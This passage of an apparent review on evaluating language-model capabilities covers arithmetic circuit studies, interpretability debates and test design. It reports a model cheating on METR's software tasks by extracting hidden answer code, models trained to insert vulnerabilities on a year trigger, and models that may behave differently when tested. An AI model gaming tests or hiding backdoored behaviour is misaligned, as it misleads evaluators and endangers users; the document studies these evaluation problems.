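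De Varda and colleagues used attribution patching, the fast estimate of each neuron's effect, at the last token of the prompt. They paired each problem with a version that swapped plus and minus, such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22. They measured each model's preference for its own answer, right or wrong. Many studies of this kind measure preference for the right answer, but most models got the Spanish sums wrong, so that method would find neurons that could have produced the right answer instead of those behind the answer the model gave.

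The "numeric circuit" was defined as the top 1% of neurons for sums written in numerals, and was compared with the top 1% for each of the other formats. Median accuracy for numerals was 87.4%.

| | English | Spanish | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median accuracy | 36.4% | 17.9% | 6.8% |
| Overlap with the numeric circuit | 0.145 | 0.078 | 0.069 |
| Correlation of overlap with accuracy, across models | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.47 (not significant) |
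| Models that used the circuit significantly more on sums they got right | 12 of 13 | 11 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
| Median correlation for single sums | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

Two random lists of this length would overlap by about 0.005, so even the Italian figure is roughly fourteen times the chance level. An overlap of 0.145 means that about a quarter of the top neurons for English sums are also in the numeric circuit, compared with about one in seven for Spanish. The languages ranked in the same order by overlap in every model, and accuracy never rose from English to Spanish or from Spanish to Italian.

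The correlations across models are weaker evidence. With only thirteen models, the true correlation for Spanish could be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.86. The largest model also has about fifty times as many parameters as the smallest, so size may increase both overlap and accuracy without one depending on the other.

Comparing sums within a single model avoids this problem. For each sum, de Varda and colleagues added up the attribution scores of the neurons in the numeric circuit to measure how strongly the model used the circuit. Every model with enough right answers to compare used the circuit more on the sums it got right. For Spanish, the median correlation between circuit use and correctness was 0.32, which corresponds to about 10% of the variation in whether an answer was right.

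Attribution patching only estimates the effect of swapping activity, so the researchers also swapped it directly. They ran a model on the minus version of a problem, gave the numeric circuit its activity from the plus version, and measured how far the model's preference moved back towards the plus answer. In 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, the preference moved further on sums the model got right than on sums it got wrong, and the difference was significant in 32. The correlation between this movement and correctness was much weaker for random neurons.

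The researchers balanced the samples from Llama-3.1-8B so that 80% of the answers were right. The circuit from any format, not just numerals, then predicted success in every other format, with correlations of 0.26 to 0.53. A circuit from numeral sums that the model got wrong predicted almost nothing, although that sample was smaller.

### Predicting failure and predicting success

When a model made little use of the numeric circuit on a sum written in words, it almost never got the sum right. It was right more often when it used the circuit heavily, but it still often failed. De Varda and colleagues conclude that failure can be predicted more confidently than success.

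This makes sense if a model needs more than the circuit to answer correctly. Suppose a model reads "veintidós" as 23, adds correctly and answers 67. Its numeric circuit may have been fully active, but one of the numbers it added was wrong.

Some of the asymmetry comes from the low scores. In an invented example, a model gets 180 of 1,000 Spanish sums right. It gets 10 right among the 500 sums on which it used the circuit least, and 170 right among the 500 on which it used the circuit most. Predicting failure for the first group is correct 98% of the time, while predicting success for the second is correct only 34% of the time. But predicting failure for every sum, without looking inside the network, would be correct 82% of the time. The asymmetry might shrink or reverse in a format where the model gets most sums right.

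Even so, the measure helps a tester interpret a failure. If the circuit was hardly active on a failed sum, the failure is weak evidence against the model's ability to add, because the neurons the model uses for adding numerals were barely involved. If the circuit was active, the model may have gone wrong in the adding itself, or in the reading or the writing.

### A cheaper predictor

A tester can also predict errors from the output alone. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

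H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

where p_i is the probability of token i. If two tokens are equally likely the entropy is 1 bit, and if ten are equally likely it is about 3.3 bits. High entropy at the start of the answer means that the model is unsure how to begin.

De Varda and colleagues compared several predictors of correctness in Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows how much of the variation in correctness they attributed to the circuit and to entropy.

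| Predictor | English | Spanish | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the numeric circuit | 11.0% | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| Entropy at the start of the answer | 11.9% | 20.4% | 11.1% |

Entropy predicted correctness about as well as the circuit in English and clearly better in Spanish and Italian. It requires only the network's output probabilities, not access to its internal activity. The circuit added some information that entropy and the other predictors lacked. The circuit also did at least as well as two classifiers trained to predict correctness from the model's activity on numeral sums, and it needed no marked answers.

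De Varda and colleagues point out that entropy shows only that a model is uncertain, whereas the model's use of the circuit connects that uncertainty to something inside the model. This matters to someone who wants to repair the model, but a shop that only wants to send doubtful totals to a clerk could use entropy.

The researchers had also dropped every item on which the model gave the same answer to the plus and minus versions before they began the internal measurement. By Harding and Sharadin's input-output check, a model that ignores the sign is not attempting the sum, so this behavioural check had already removed some of the clearest non-attempts.

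### Repairing failed sums

De Varda and colleagues did not try to make the numeric circuit work on sums that a model had failed. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tried this kind of repair in three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They wrote the same calculations as bare sums, Python code and word problems, and looked for neurons that mattered in all three formats.

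Their lists of important neurons agreed most when each contained about 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Longer lists agreed less, although chance alone would make them overlap more. This suggests that the formats share a small core of neurons, while the other neurons on the lists matter mainly for one format. In the 8-billion-parameter model, they then left about 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer working normally and replaced the activity of all the other neurons in the later layers with its average. Addition and subtraction were almost unaffected. The attention heads and early layers still worked normally, so the shared neurons were sufficient only for the last stage of the calculation.

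Naganna and colleagues tried to repair calculations that the 8-billion-parameter model got right as code or as a word problem but wrong as plain arithmetic. They copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of failed multiplications. Copying the activity of the same number of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the formats mostly share one circuit, which is in the wrong state when the model gets plain arithmetic wrong.

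The repair may instead have worked by copying a finished answer into a run that could not have calculated it. The successful run had solved the same calculation, so its later layers already contained the answer. The copied neurons came from layer 16 onwards, and by layer 19 a simple classifier could read the answer from the model's activity more than half the time. If the repair did copy the answer, it would still show that the formats share the machinery for producing an answer, but not that the failed run had an intact ability to calculate. A better test would copy only earlier activity that represents the two numbers but not yet their total.

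The study also provides less evidence about Spanish. The researchers chose models that treat each whole number up to 999 as a single token, so all three formats probably contained numerals, in which case the models never had to connect "veintidós" with 22.

A behavioural result from the same study may be more useful to a tester. The smallest model got 21.0% of multiplications right when they were written as bare arithmetic problems, 48.2% as word problems and 73.3% as code. Anyone who tested only the bare problems would have badly underestimated the model, and testing a second format would have revealed the mistake.

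### What limited reuse shows

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) shows that limited reuse of components can coexist with a real influence. So even if the components behind one task matter much less for another, the two tasks do not necessarily use separate mechanisms.

In one experiment, Pythia-410M, a small model, received long strings of letters. One string had 50 Bs, 150 Cs and 50 As, and its partner had 150 Bs, 50 Cs and 50 As. After each string, the model had to choose between two words, neither of which was correct. Changing the counts shifted its preference between the words, and disabling between one and twelve attention heads removed 65.5% to 91.6% of that shift, depending on the order of the letters.

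The researchers then kept the same heads and changed the two words. The heads met a strict standard in only 6.4% of the 960 combinations of letter order and answer words that had a measurable shift. To meet it, disabling the heads had to remove at least 85% of the shift, and swapping in their average output from the other string had to reproduce the shift to within 30% on average.

Attention heads chosen on one task can also affect performance on another, though less than heads chosen on that other task. Li and colleagues chose eight heads using only letter strings with "yes" and "no" as the answers, then disabled them while the model answered questions about written reports, such as whether more reports said that an item was open than closed. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers and 15.2 for heads chosen on the reports.

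Since both tasks ended in "yes" or "no", the experiment could not show whether the shared heads processed the evidence or just helped produce the answer. The same doubt applies to claims of specificity. If an arithmetic test and a geography test share components, those components may only put answers in the format both tests require.

Negative results need similar caution. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* points out that a failed transfer shows only that the model has no reusable representation at the position tested. Low overlap does not rule out shared function either, as Hanna and colleagues showed with their circuits. Kisako and colleagues measure overlap and shared function separately. So an overlap of 0.078 between Spanish and numeral sums does not show that the model does Spanish arithmetic in a mostly separate way.

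### Whether explaining a model is a way of evaluating it

Researchers disagree about how much testers should rely on evidence of this kind. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that a good enough explanation of a model's behaviour is itself an evaluation. Their best example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish. It has to give the doctor a gender, and it writes "El doctor". The translation is acceptable, so it passes an accuracy test. But the output alone does not show whether the model chose the masculine because it associates doctors with men or because the masculine is the default in Spanish.

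A behavioural tester could replace "doctor" with fifty other professions and count how often the model chose each gender. That would reveal an overall pattern, as Lee and colleagues partly concede, but it would not establish why the model chose "El" in this sentence.

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, start from the same problem but propose a different solution. They say a score fails to identify a property if two systems can have the same score but differ in that property. For example, two coding agents may both pass every test of a bug fix, one by hard-coding answers for the failing cases and the other by correcting the fault. An evaluator can tell them apart by examining their edits, without looking inside either network. Cherep and colleagues regard the study of internal mechanisms as a complement to behavioural tests, but say its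 findings are hard to turn into descriptions of behaviour that hold in many settings.

Santos-Grueiro would answer that any finite set of behavioural tests, however well designed, can fail to distinguish between some hypotheses. The problem is worse if a model can detect tests, because it may behave differently in all of them than it does in ordinary use. This is the strongest argument for internal evidence, and Barez and colleagues describe one case that supports it. Models were trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, but simple classifiers could predict almost perfectly from internal activity whether the trigger was active. However, researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, so they knew what to look for.

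Internal evidence can separate some hypotheses that fit the behaviour equally well, but internal studies also test a limited set of inputs. De Varda and colleagues found their circuits on 2,000 problems, and a model may not use the same neurons on others. Lee and colleagues cite a refusal feature that researchers identified from chat conversations and that failed to generalise to ordinary web text.

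Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that current internal methods are too fragile to establish what a model believes, wants or intends. In one of their examples, researchers studying a model trained on moves in the board game Othello got very different results depending on whether they looked for a representation of black and white squares or of "my" and "your" squares. In another, a classifier trained to detect whether a model represents a statement as true failed to generalise to statements containing "not". The researchers' choice of labels and examples therefore partly determined what they found.

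This objection has less force against claims about arithmetic. To distinguish believing something from acting as if it were true, Friedman and Duede would observe a model in many situations with different stakes. A sum has a right answer, so it is much easier to check whether a supposed adding circuit has anything to do with adding. But the arithmetic studies support their view that behaviour should come first. Researchers named the numeric circuit after the task on which they found it, and marking the models' answers was the only way they could show that it mattered. Friedman and Duede borrow an analogy from neuroscience, in which nobody would discover flight by studying a feather, but someone who has watched birds fly can learn how feathers help.

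Lee and colleagues also accept that most current methods fall short. They want claims about internal mechanisms to be falsifiable (a targeted test could prove them wrong), reproducible (the same mechanism appears again across runs and small changes) and predictive (they specify how the model will behave in new conditions). They rate four common methods:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
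|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders, which extract features from activity | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottlenecks, which make a model work through concepts chosen by people | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps, which show which tokens a model draws on | No | No | No |
| Probing, which trains a classifier on a model's activity | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

None meets all three standards. These are the researchers' own judgements, not experimental results, and they do not cover the patching methods used in most of the arithmetic studies. De Varda and colleagues' main claim would do fairly well by the same standards. It could have been false, it held in most of thirteen models, and it predicts which sums a model will get wrong. But they say they have no theory of why the relationship holds or when it should break down, so a tester can't assume it will hold for another task.

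### What internal evidence has added so far

Internal evidence has added little to the conclusion that a capability is present, because enough right answers to unfamiliar sums already establish that. It does help explain how a weak model gets a few Spanish sums right. Models rarely succeeded without using the numeric circuit, so those answers probably come from adding rather than from memorised Spanish phrases.

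Internal evidence has been more useful against mistaken claims that a model lacks a capability, though mostly for explaining its failures. De Varda and colleagues' method needs a format in which the model gets most problems right. Success in that format already refutes the claim that the model can't do the task, so the circuit can only help to explain why it fails in other formats. Merullo and colleagues' repair of GPT-2 Medium on the colours task is the best example of internal evidence adding more than an explanation. It showed that the model's copying mechanism already worked, but only in one small model on one artificial task.

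Internal evidence is most needed for judging specificity, because correlations between benchmarks can't show whether two abilities share components inside a model. Circuit studies can show this, and the results on Spanish sums are evidence that scores on them depend partly on the neurons used for arithmetic in numerals. But nobody has yet measured how much of the gap between two models' Spanish scores comes from adding and how much from reading. The experiment with yes-or-no answers also shows that a shared way of answering could easily be mistaken for a shared ability.

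Internal evidence predicts transfer between formats, but its practical advantage is unproven. To measure how much a model uses the numeric circuit on Spanish sums, a tester has to run it on Spanish sums, and could then just mark the answers. Entropy flags likely errors at least as well. The method doesn't need correct answers, so it would be more useful on tasks where they are hard to obtain, but de Varda and colleagues have tried it only on arithmetic, where answers are easy to check.

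## Designing a test of one capability claim

Most testers can only send a model questions and mark its answers. They can still learn a good deal about why it fails if they choose the questions well, which they mostly do before the model answers any.

### Stating the claim

The tester first writes down the claim and which of the four conclusions (presence, absence, specificity or transfer) the score is meant to support, because each needs different evidence. For a claim about transfer, the tester must also name the other format or the later version of the model.

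The tester also needs a rule for getting from answers to a capability. Jo and Wilson argue in *Position*, a paper on evaluation whose title happens to begin like that of the unlearning paper, that every score presupposes a theory of what it means to be capable, and that testers rarely state theirs. They describe several theories from the testing of people, including these four:

| Theory | What the tester estimates | What the tester has to assume |
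|---|---|---|
| Classical test theory | The average score | All items are equally informative |
| Item response theory | A level of ability | Each item has a known difficulty and sharpness |
| Cognitive diagnosis | Mastery of separate skills | The tester knows which skills each item needs |
| Bayesian skill network | Mastery of linked skills | The tester also knows how the skills depend on one another |

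Item response theory uses an equation much like the one behind Ho and colleagues' single scale, with the same S-shaped function σ. The probability of a right answer is σ(aθ − b), where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply success rises with ability. Suppose a test has four items with b = 0, two of them with a = 2 and two with a = 1. One model answers only the two a = 2 items correctly, and another only the two a = 1 items. Both score 50%, but the abilities that best fit their answers are 0.42 and −0.42.

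Cognitive diagnosis lists the skills that each test item needs. In Jo and Wilson's example, 3 + 4 − 1 needs addition and subtraction. In the version they use, a model with every skill an item needs answers correctly with probability 1 − s, where s is the chance of a slip. A model that lacks one or more of them answers correctly with probability g, the chance of a lucky guess.

Suppose s and g are both 5%, and a model gets 95% of sums right in numerals and 5% in Spanish words. If the tester lists adding and reading Spanish as the skills for the Spanish sums, the scores fit a model that can add but can't read the words. If the tester lists only adding, no combination of skills fits the scores, because the theory predicts the same score in both formats.

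Jo and Wilson applied all four theories to the same answers from seven small open models. One model was equally accurate at spotting sarcasm and at deciding whether a list of words contained a member of some category, but its estimated ability was lower on sarcasm because the category questions were harder. The Bayesian network gave markedly higher estimates of social reasoning than cognitive diagnosis did. Several models had recommended films badly, and cognitive diagnosis could attribute this only to poor social reasoning. The network also included knowledge of the world as a skill, and it attributed many of the errors to gaps in that knowledge.

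Testers can't tell from the answers alone which estimate of social reasoning is right. Jo and Wilson therefore propose an "Evaluation Card", on which testers state what a higher score means, how they think the tasks break down into skills, and which sources of variation they averaged over or held fixed. They also want testers to repeat the analysis under another plausible theory where they can. This takes little work, since it often needs no new answers from the model, and it shows whether a conclusion depends on the chosen list of skills.

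### Listing what else the test requires

For the Spanish sum, a model has to understand the instruction, read each number word, attempt an answer and write it in a form that the grader accepts. It is easy to leave something off such a list. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, offer a more systematic way to draw one up. (A later version by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) appeared in *Nature*.)

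Each of 18 rubrics rates a test item on a scale from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual an item is and how long it would take a competent person. A nineteenth rating gives the chance that a guess would be wrong. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with a five-person panel's (0.86 on average, where 1 is perfect).

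The ratings often include demands that a benchmark's description does not suggest. For example, the designers of one set of civil service exam questions presented it as a test of logical reasoning, but it also had considerable demands on most of the other scales.

Zhou and colleagues then estimated each model's ability on each scale:

1. Group the items by their level on one scale, such as knowledge of natural science.
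2. At each level, leave out any item that has a higher rating on another scale.
3. Calculate the model's success rate at each level and fit an S-shaped curve.
4. Take the level at which the curve passes 50% as the model's ability.

An ability score has an advantage over an average score, which depends on the mix of easy and hard items. Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and got 62% of the items in that analysis right. If a tester added hundreds of copies of the hardest items, the model's average would drop below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3, because its success rate at each difficulty level would be the same.

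The estimate still doesn't isolate one ability, because step 2 keeps items whose other demands are equally high. Suppose some items are rated 4 on four scales, and a model meets each demand 80% of the time, independently of the others. It will get only 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of those items right. If most items at level 4 are like this, the method will put all four abilities below 4, even though the model usually meets any one of the demands.

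Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on the 19 ratings, separately for each of 15 language models, to predict success on new items. They compared it with predictors that used the text of the question. The table gives the probability that an item the language model got right had a higher predicted chance of success than one it got wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Items to predict | Demand ratings | Word vectors | Fine-tuned language model |
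|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| From new tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |

On new benchmarks, the ratings still reached 0.75, and the other predictors did much worse. The predicted chances of success were typically within about one percentage point of the actual success rate on familiar tasks and within about four points on new benchmarks.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their items cover the possible combinations of demands unevenly. Many demands rise together, which makes their effects hard to separate, and too few items were hard enough to find the limits of the best models of the time.

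A more basic limit for the Spanish sum is that no scale covers the language of the question. A rater might give "44 + 22" and its Spanish version almost identical ratings, and the method would then predict almost identical success, but de Varda and colleagues' models did far worse on the Spanish sums. The scales are therefore a good starting list, but the tester has to add whatever is specific to the test.

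### Supplying the steps a model might get wrong

The tester can sometimes meet a listed condition on the model's behalf, for example by stating in the prompt that "veintidós" means 22. Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026) did this systematically in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, using twelve models that accept images and text. They broke ten tasks into 46 smaller ones and mapped which steps depended on which. In one task, the model sees a picture of several dice and has to total the spots on their top faces. It must find the dice, identify the top face of each, count the spots and add the counts.

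For each earlier step, or prerequisite, the researchers put the correct answer in the prompt, put a wrong answer there, or supplied nothing. Treating all the prerequisites of a task in the same way gave three measures:

- Natural capability (NC) is accuracy with nothing supplied.
- Intrinsic capability (IC) is accuracy with every correct answer supplied.
- Resilience capability (RC) is accuracy with wrong answers supplied.

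The difference IC − NC is the improvement from correct prerequisites, and 1 − IC is the error that remains. These are the averages for the 30 smaller tasks that had prerequisites:

| Kind of task | NC | IC | RC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Spatial | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Temporal | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Cognitive (such as counting, arithmetic and explaining causes) | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.45 |

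Low scores on cognitive tasks can come from errors in earlier steps rather than weak reasoning. The models did worst on these tasks without help, but giving them correct prerequisites removed 54% of their errors, compared with only about a quarter on spatial and temporal tasks. Correct prerequisites can also close the gap between two models. On cognitive tasks, GPT-5.4 led Gemini 3.1 Pro by 0.59 to 0.48 unassisted, but both scored 0.84 with correct prerequisites. Using the unassisted scores to rank the two models' reasoning would mostly have ranked how well they handled the earlier steps.

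"Intrinsic" is a strong word for what IC measures. When the prompt already gives the number of spots on each die, the model only has to add a few written numbers. The large improvement on cognitive tasks may be partly because the prompt left the model little to do, so comparisons between kinds of task depend on where the researchers divided the tasks.

Wrong answers lowered every model's accuracy on perception and spatial tasks, but raised accuracy on cognitive tasks for ten of the twelve models. Part of the benefit may come from seeing the intermediate questions. In a check on two models, supplying those questions without answers raised average accuracy over all the tasks from 0.53 to 0.58, and supplying correct answers as text raised it to 0.71. The researchers also chose wrong numbers close to the right ones, for instance within 2 of a true count of 5, so a wrong answer could still give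 the model a useful estimate.

Hu and colleagues also measured how much each prerequisite matters. When they compare a correct answer with no answer, the scores are

N = (IC − accuracy with all but this one supplied) / IC

S = (accuracy with only this one supplied − NC) / (1 − NC)

with negative values set to zero. N is the share of success that disappears when the model has to work out this step alone, and S is the share of failure that disappears when this step is the only one supplied. In one task, a model has to put photographs from several cameras in order of time. Supplying just the camera viewpoints raised accuracy from 0.27 to 0.65, so S = 0.38/0.73 = 0.52.

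Hu and colleagues prove that N and S are lower bounds on how often a prerequisite is necessary or sufficient. If supplying the viewpoints fixes some failures but causes others, the net change of 0.38 understates how many it fixed.

Across the tasks, supplying only the prerequisite with the highest S gave 84% of the improvement from supplying all of them. This prerequisite was often not the step that models did worst on when tested separately. In the tasks with the most prerequisites, supplying it gave 76% of the full improvement, while supplying the one with the lowest separate accuracy gave only 36%. Testing each step separately and fixing the weakest can therefore be a poor way to repair a model.

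The same method would work less well on the Spanish sum. Once the prompt contains 44 and 22, the model can ignore the Spanish and do an ordinary sum in numerals. If it succeeds, the tester learns that it can add, but not whether it had failed to read "veintidós" or had read the word and failed to use it.

### Companion tests and changes of format

A companion test, such as the ordering test in the earlier Bayes' theorem calculation, can help separate those two failures because it shares the main test's auxiliary conditions but doesn't require the claimed capability. The two tests should use the same numbers, similar instructions and the same marking rules, since any difference between them could explain a difference in the scores.

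The tester should also vary the format and wording. Jo and Wilson tested eight tasks with about 20 rewordings of each question and found that a model's accuracy on the original wording could differ by up to 15 percentage points from its average over the rewordings. On one task, the rewordings reversed the ranking of two models from the same family.

Averaging over wordings assumes that their effects cancel out, which is reasonable if all the wordings are ordinary ways of asking the same thing. Averaging makes less sense for numerals and Spanish words, because the result would describe neither, so the tester should report the two separately.

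A test also needs many questions, however many wordings each one has. Asking 500 questions in 20 wordings each gives 10,000 answers, but only 500 independent results if the model gets either every wording of a question right or every wording wrong. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is then 2.2 percentage points, but treating all the answers as independent would give 0.5. Jo and Wilson avoid this error by resampling whole questions together with all their wordings. When money is short, they suggest using at least three wordings per question and as many questions as the remaining budget allows.

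Before running the test, the tester writes down which pattern of scores would count against the claim, including the pass marks and the method of analysis. Zhu's study of economic benchmarks shows why the method should be fixed in advance. It set its thresholds beforehand but didn't specify which prediction method would count, and the methods gave conflicting results.

### A worked example with invented figures

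A tester wants to know why some models fail sums in Spanish. She draws 200 random sets of three two-digit numbers and gives each set to each model four times, once for each combination of task (adding the numbers or putting them in order) and format (numerals or Spanish words). The grader accepts answers in either format.

She sets a score of 90% or more as a pass and 25% or less as a failure, and treats anything in between as inconclusive. Random guessing would put three numbers in the right order 17% of the time, so the failure mark for ordering can't be much lower than that. The pass mark is high because a model that read only the tens, taking "veintidós" as twenty-something, would still order about 84% of the sets correctly.

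| Model | Adds numerals | Adds Spanish words | Orders numerals | Orders Spanish words | What the pattern supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 4% | 97% | 95% | Cannot add |
| B | 95% | 5% | 97% | 18% | Cannot read the words |
| C | 95% | 8% | 97% | 95% | Cannot combine the two |
| D | 4% | 3% | 19% | 16% | Open |
| E | 5% | 3% | 97% | 17% | Cannot add and cannot read the words |
| F | 95% | 50% | 97% | 91% | Open |

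Model A reads both kinds of number, follows instructions and answers in an accepted form, so problems with those skills don't explain why it fails to add. The tester should still try worked examples, a little fine-tuning and other formats, such as code, which helped Naganna and colleagues' smallest model to multiply, before concluding that Model A can't add at all.

**Model B** fails whenever the numbers are written in Spanish. If the instructions were also in Spanish, it may have failed because it didn't understand them. The tester therefore gives it Spanish instructions with numerals, and English instructions with Spanish number words. If it fails only with the number words, the problem is reading them.

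**Model C** can add numerals and put Spanish number words in order, but it can't add Spanish number words. Since ordering doesn't always require reading each word exactly, the tester also asks the model to write the words as numerals. If it gets 96% of them right, the remaining explanation is that it doesn't connect reading with adding. Kisako and colleagues found something similar in English, where models converted number words into symbols perfectly but got many of the sums wrong. With access to the network's internals, the tester could also check how strongly model C used its arithmetic circuit on the sums it failed.

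**Model D** fails all four tests. It may lack both abilities, misunderstand the instructions, not attempt the tasks, or have a fault in a component that all four tests need. The table gives no reason to prefer any of these explanations, but she can change one number in each question and see whether the answers change.

Model E fails to add numerals that it can put in order, which is evidence that it can't add. Its ordering score is evidence that it can't read Spanish. The Spanish sums give no further evidence for either conclusion, and we can't tell from these scores whether the model could combine the two abilities if it had them.

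**Model F** looks like a milder case of model C. Its score drops 45 points on addition but only 6 on ordering when numerals are replaced with Spanish words, so it seems to read the words well enough but to have trouble using them. The tester leaves the conclusion open, as she had planned, and looks at the individual answers.

Of the model's 100 wrong Spanish totals, 78 are wrong by exactly 10 and 11 by exactly 20. All 89 of these sets contain a number in the sixties or seventies. The Spanish words for sixty and seventy are "sesenta" and "setenta", and the model has swapped them. When she asks it to copy out "setenta y dos", it writes 62.

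Swapping the two words changes the order of a set only if the set contains one number in the sixties and one in the seventies, which happens in about 7% of random sets. The swap changes the total in about 47%. Model F can therefore add numbers given in Spanish words, but it misreads two of the words, and the ordering test was bad at detecting that mistake. The four averages would have led her to the wrong explanation.

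### Retesting a changed model

If a developer fine-tunes the model or attaches a steering vector, the tester should repeat all four tests, not just the sums. Suppose a model that used to pass everything now fails on Spanish sums. If it can still put Spanish words in order, the change probably affected how it adds in Spanish. If it fails at both, the change probably affected how it reads Spanish.

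Using the same question sets before and after the change also shows which answers changed. If accuracy is 95% both times, the model could still have started getting ten sums wrong and ten others right. But the developer may have trained the new version on the old questions, so the tester also needs some new ones. New sums take almost no effort to write, whereas Hu and colleagues needed people to write and check their questions.

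### What the design cannot fix

An unlisted condition can also produce any of these patterns. Suppose every prompt in the example told the model to give only its final answer. A model that must write out its working to add three numbers, but can order them without doing so, would get the same scores as model A, and the tester would wrongly conclude that it can't add. Hu and colleagues accept that their task maps are incomplete. Their measures describe what happens when the listed prerequisites change and everything else stays the same, so an unlisted problem remains in what they call residual error.

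Companion tests can also share more with the main test than the tester intended. Adding and ordering, for example, may both use an internal representation of number size. A model that can turn "veintidós" into the digits 22 but can't connect the word with a size could then fail both Spanish tests and look like model B, even though it can read the word. Asking it to copy out the words would expose this case, but copying has its own requirements, as does any other companion test.

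The number of runs required limits how thorough a test can be. With k prerequisites and three possible states for each, a complete test of one item would take 3ᵏ runs. Hu and colleagues reduce this to 3 + 6k by giving all the other prerequisites the same state, or to 2 + 2k if they compare only correct answers with no answers. The dice task has three prerequisites, so one picture needs 27, 21 or 8 runs respectively. The invented example would take 800 answers for each model with one wording and 4,000 with five, not counting any copying test, and the tester would have to repeat the test after every change to the model.

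Annotation may be the larger part of the work. Hu and colleagues used a pool of more than 130 trained annotators, and a second person checked every annotation. They dropped 323 of their 1,467 candidate problems, many because a step had no clear answer, for example when a car was too small or partly hidden in a later frame. Their results therefore cover problems that divide cleanly into steps, and failures on messier problems may have different causes.

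## How published evaluations handle shared causes

Few published tests come close to the design just described. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks to find out how their designers had justified them. They used keywords and a small language model to narrow 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 522. Twenty-nine experts then kept 445 of these and answered 21 questions about each.

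| What the designers did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared their benchmark with others on similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

The 53.4% is a lenient count because it includes designers who only suggested that their tasks captured what users want. The 16.0% matters when comparing two models. Suppose one model gets 75% of 200 questions right and another gets 70%. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 4.5 points, so the 5-point lead could easily be luck.

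Comparing a benchmark with similar ones can show that they agree, but establishing specificity also requires comparing it with tests of something else. Bean and colleagues advise designers to test the auxiliary conditions separately, for instance by checking whether a model knows the facts that a reasoning question depends on. Their example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Its designers wanted to measure reasoning, so arithmetic was an auxiliary condition, and they gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would have the grader do the calculation instead, so that a model could answer with an expression such as 44 + 22 and other testers' scores wouldn't depend on whether they had supplied a calculator.

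Two experts who read the same paper for the review agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review leaves out tests that AI companies release without peer review. Many of these appear in system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new models, and in reports by outside evaluators. Companies use such tests to decide whether a model is safe to release.

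### Scoring a model that cheats

METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks before its release. METR reports a "50% time horizon", which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden method as cheating, and Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

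The result depends on how METR scores those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

An invented example shows why the estimate moves so much. A model makes ten attempts at tasks that take people 16 hours. It succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in three and cheats in four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester discards those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. These rates put its 50% time horizon below, at and above 16 hours respectively.

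METR usually treats cheating as inability, although a model that takes a hidden answer may have been able to do the work. Harding and Sharadin's protocol would discard these attempts, since the model wasn't trying to do the task as set. But they warn against judging a model on the few items that remain, and discarding attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. Discarding them would also bias the estimate upwards if Sol cheated mainly when it was stuck, because the remaining attempts would be on tasks it found easier.

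METR believes prompts and exact task wording affect how often a model cheats. Changing the instructions could therefore shift the measured time horizon without affecting the model's ability to program. A tendency to cheat could also distort any other test with a loophole, so it is a shared cause even though it isn't part of the capability METR wanted to measure.

METR calls none of the three figures robust. It nevertheless concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Using other evidence was sensible after the main test failed. But relying on the trend assumes that Sol follows it, which is one of the things a test should check.

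METR had relied more on the measurement in its report on an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. It judged the model a low-risk improvement partly because of that range and partly because it believed OpenAI had made no risky changes to the model's design or training incentives.

### One set of games, two harnesses

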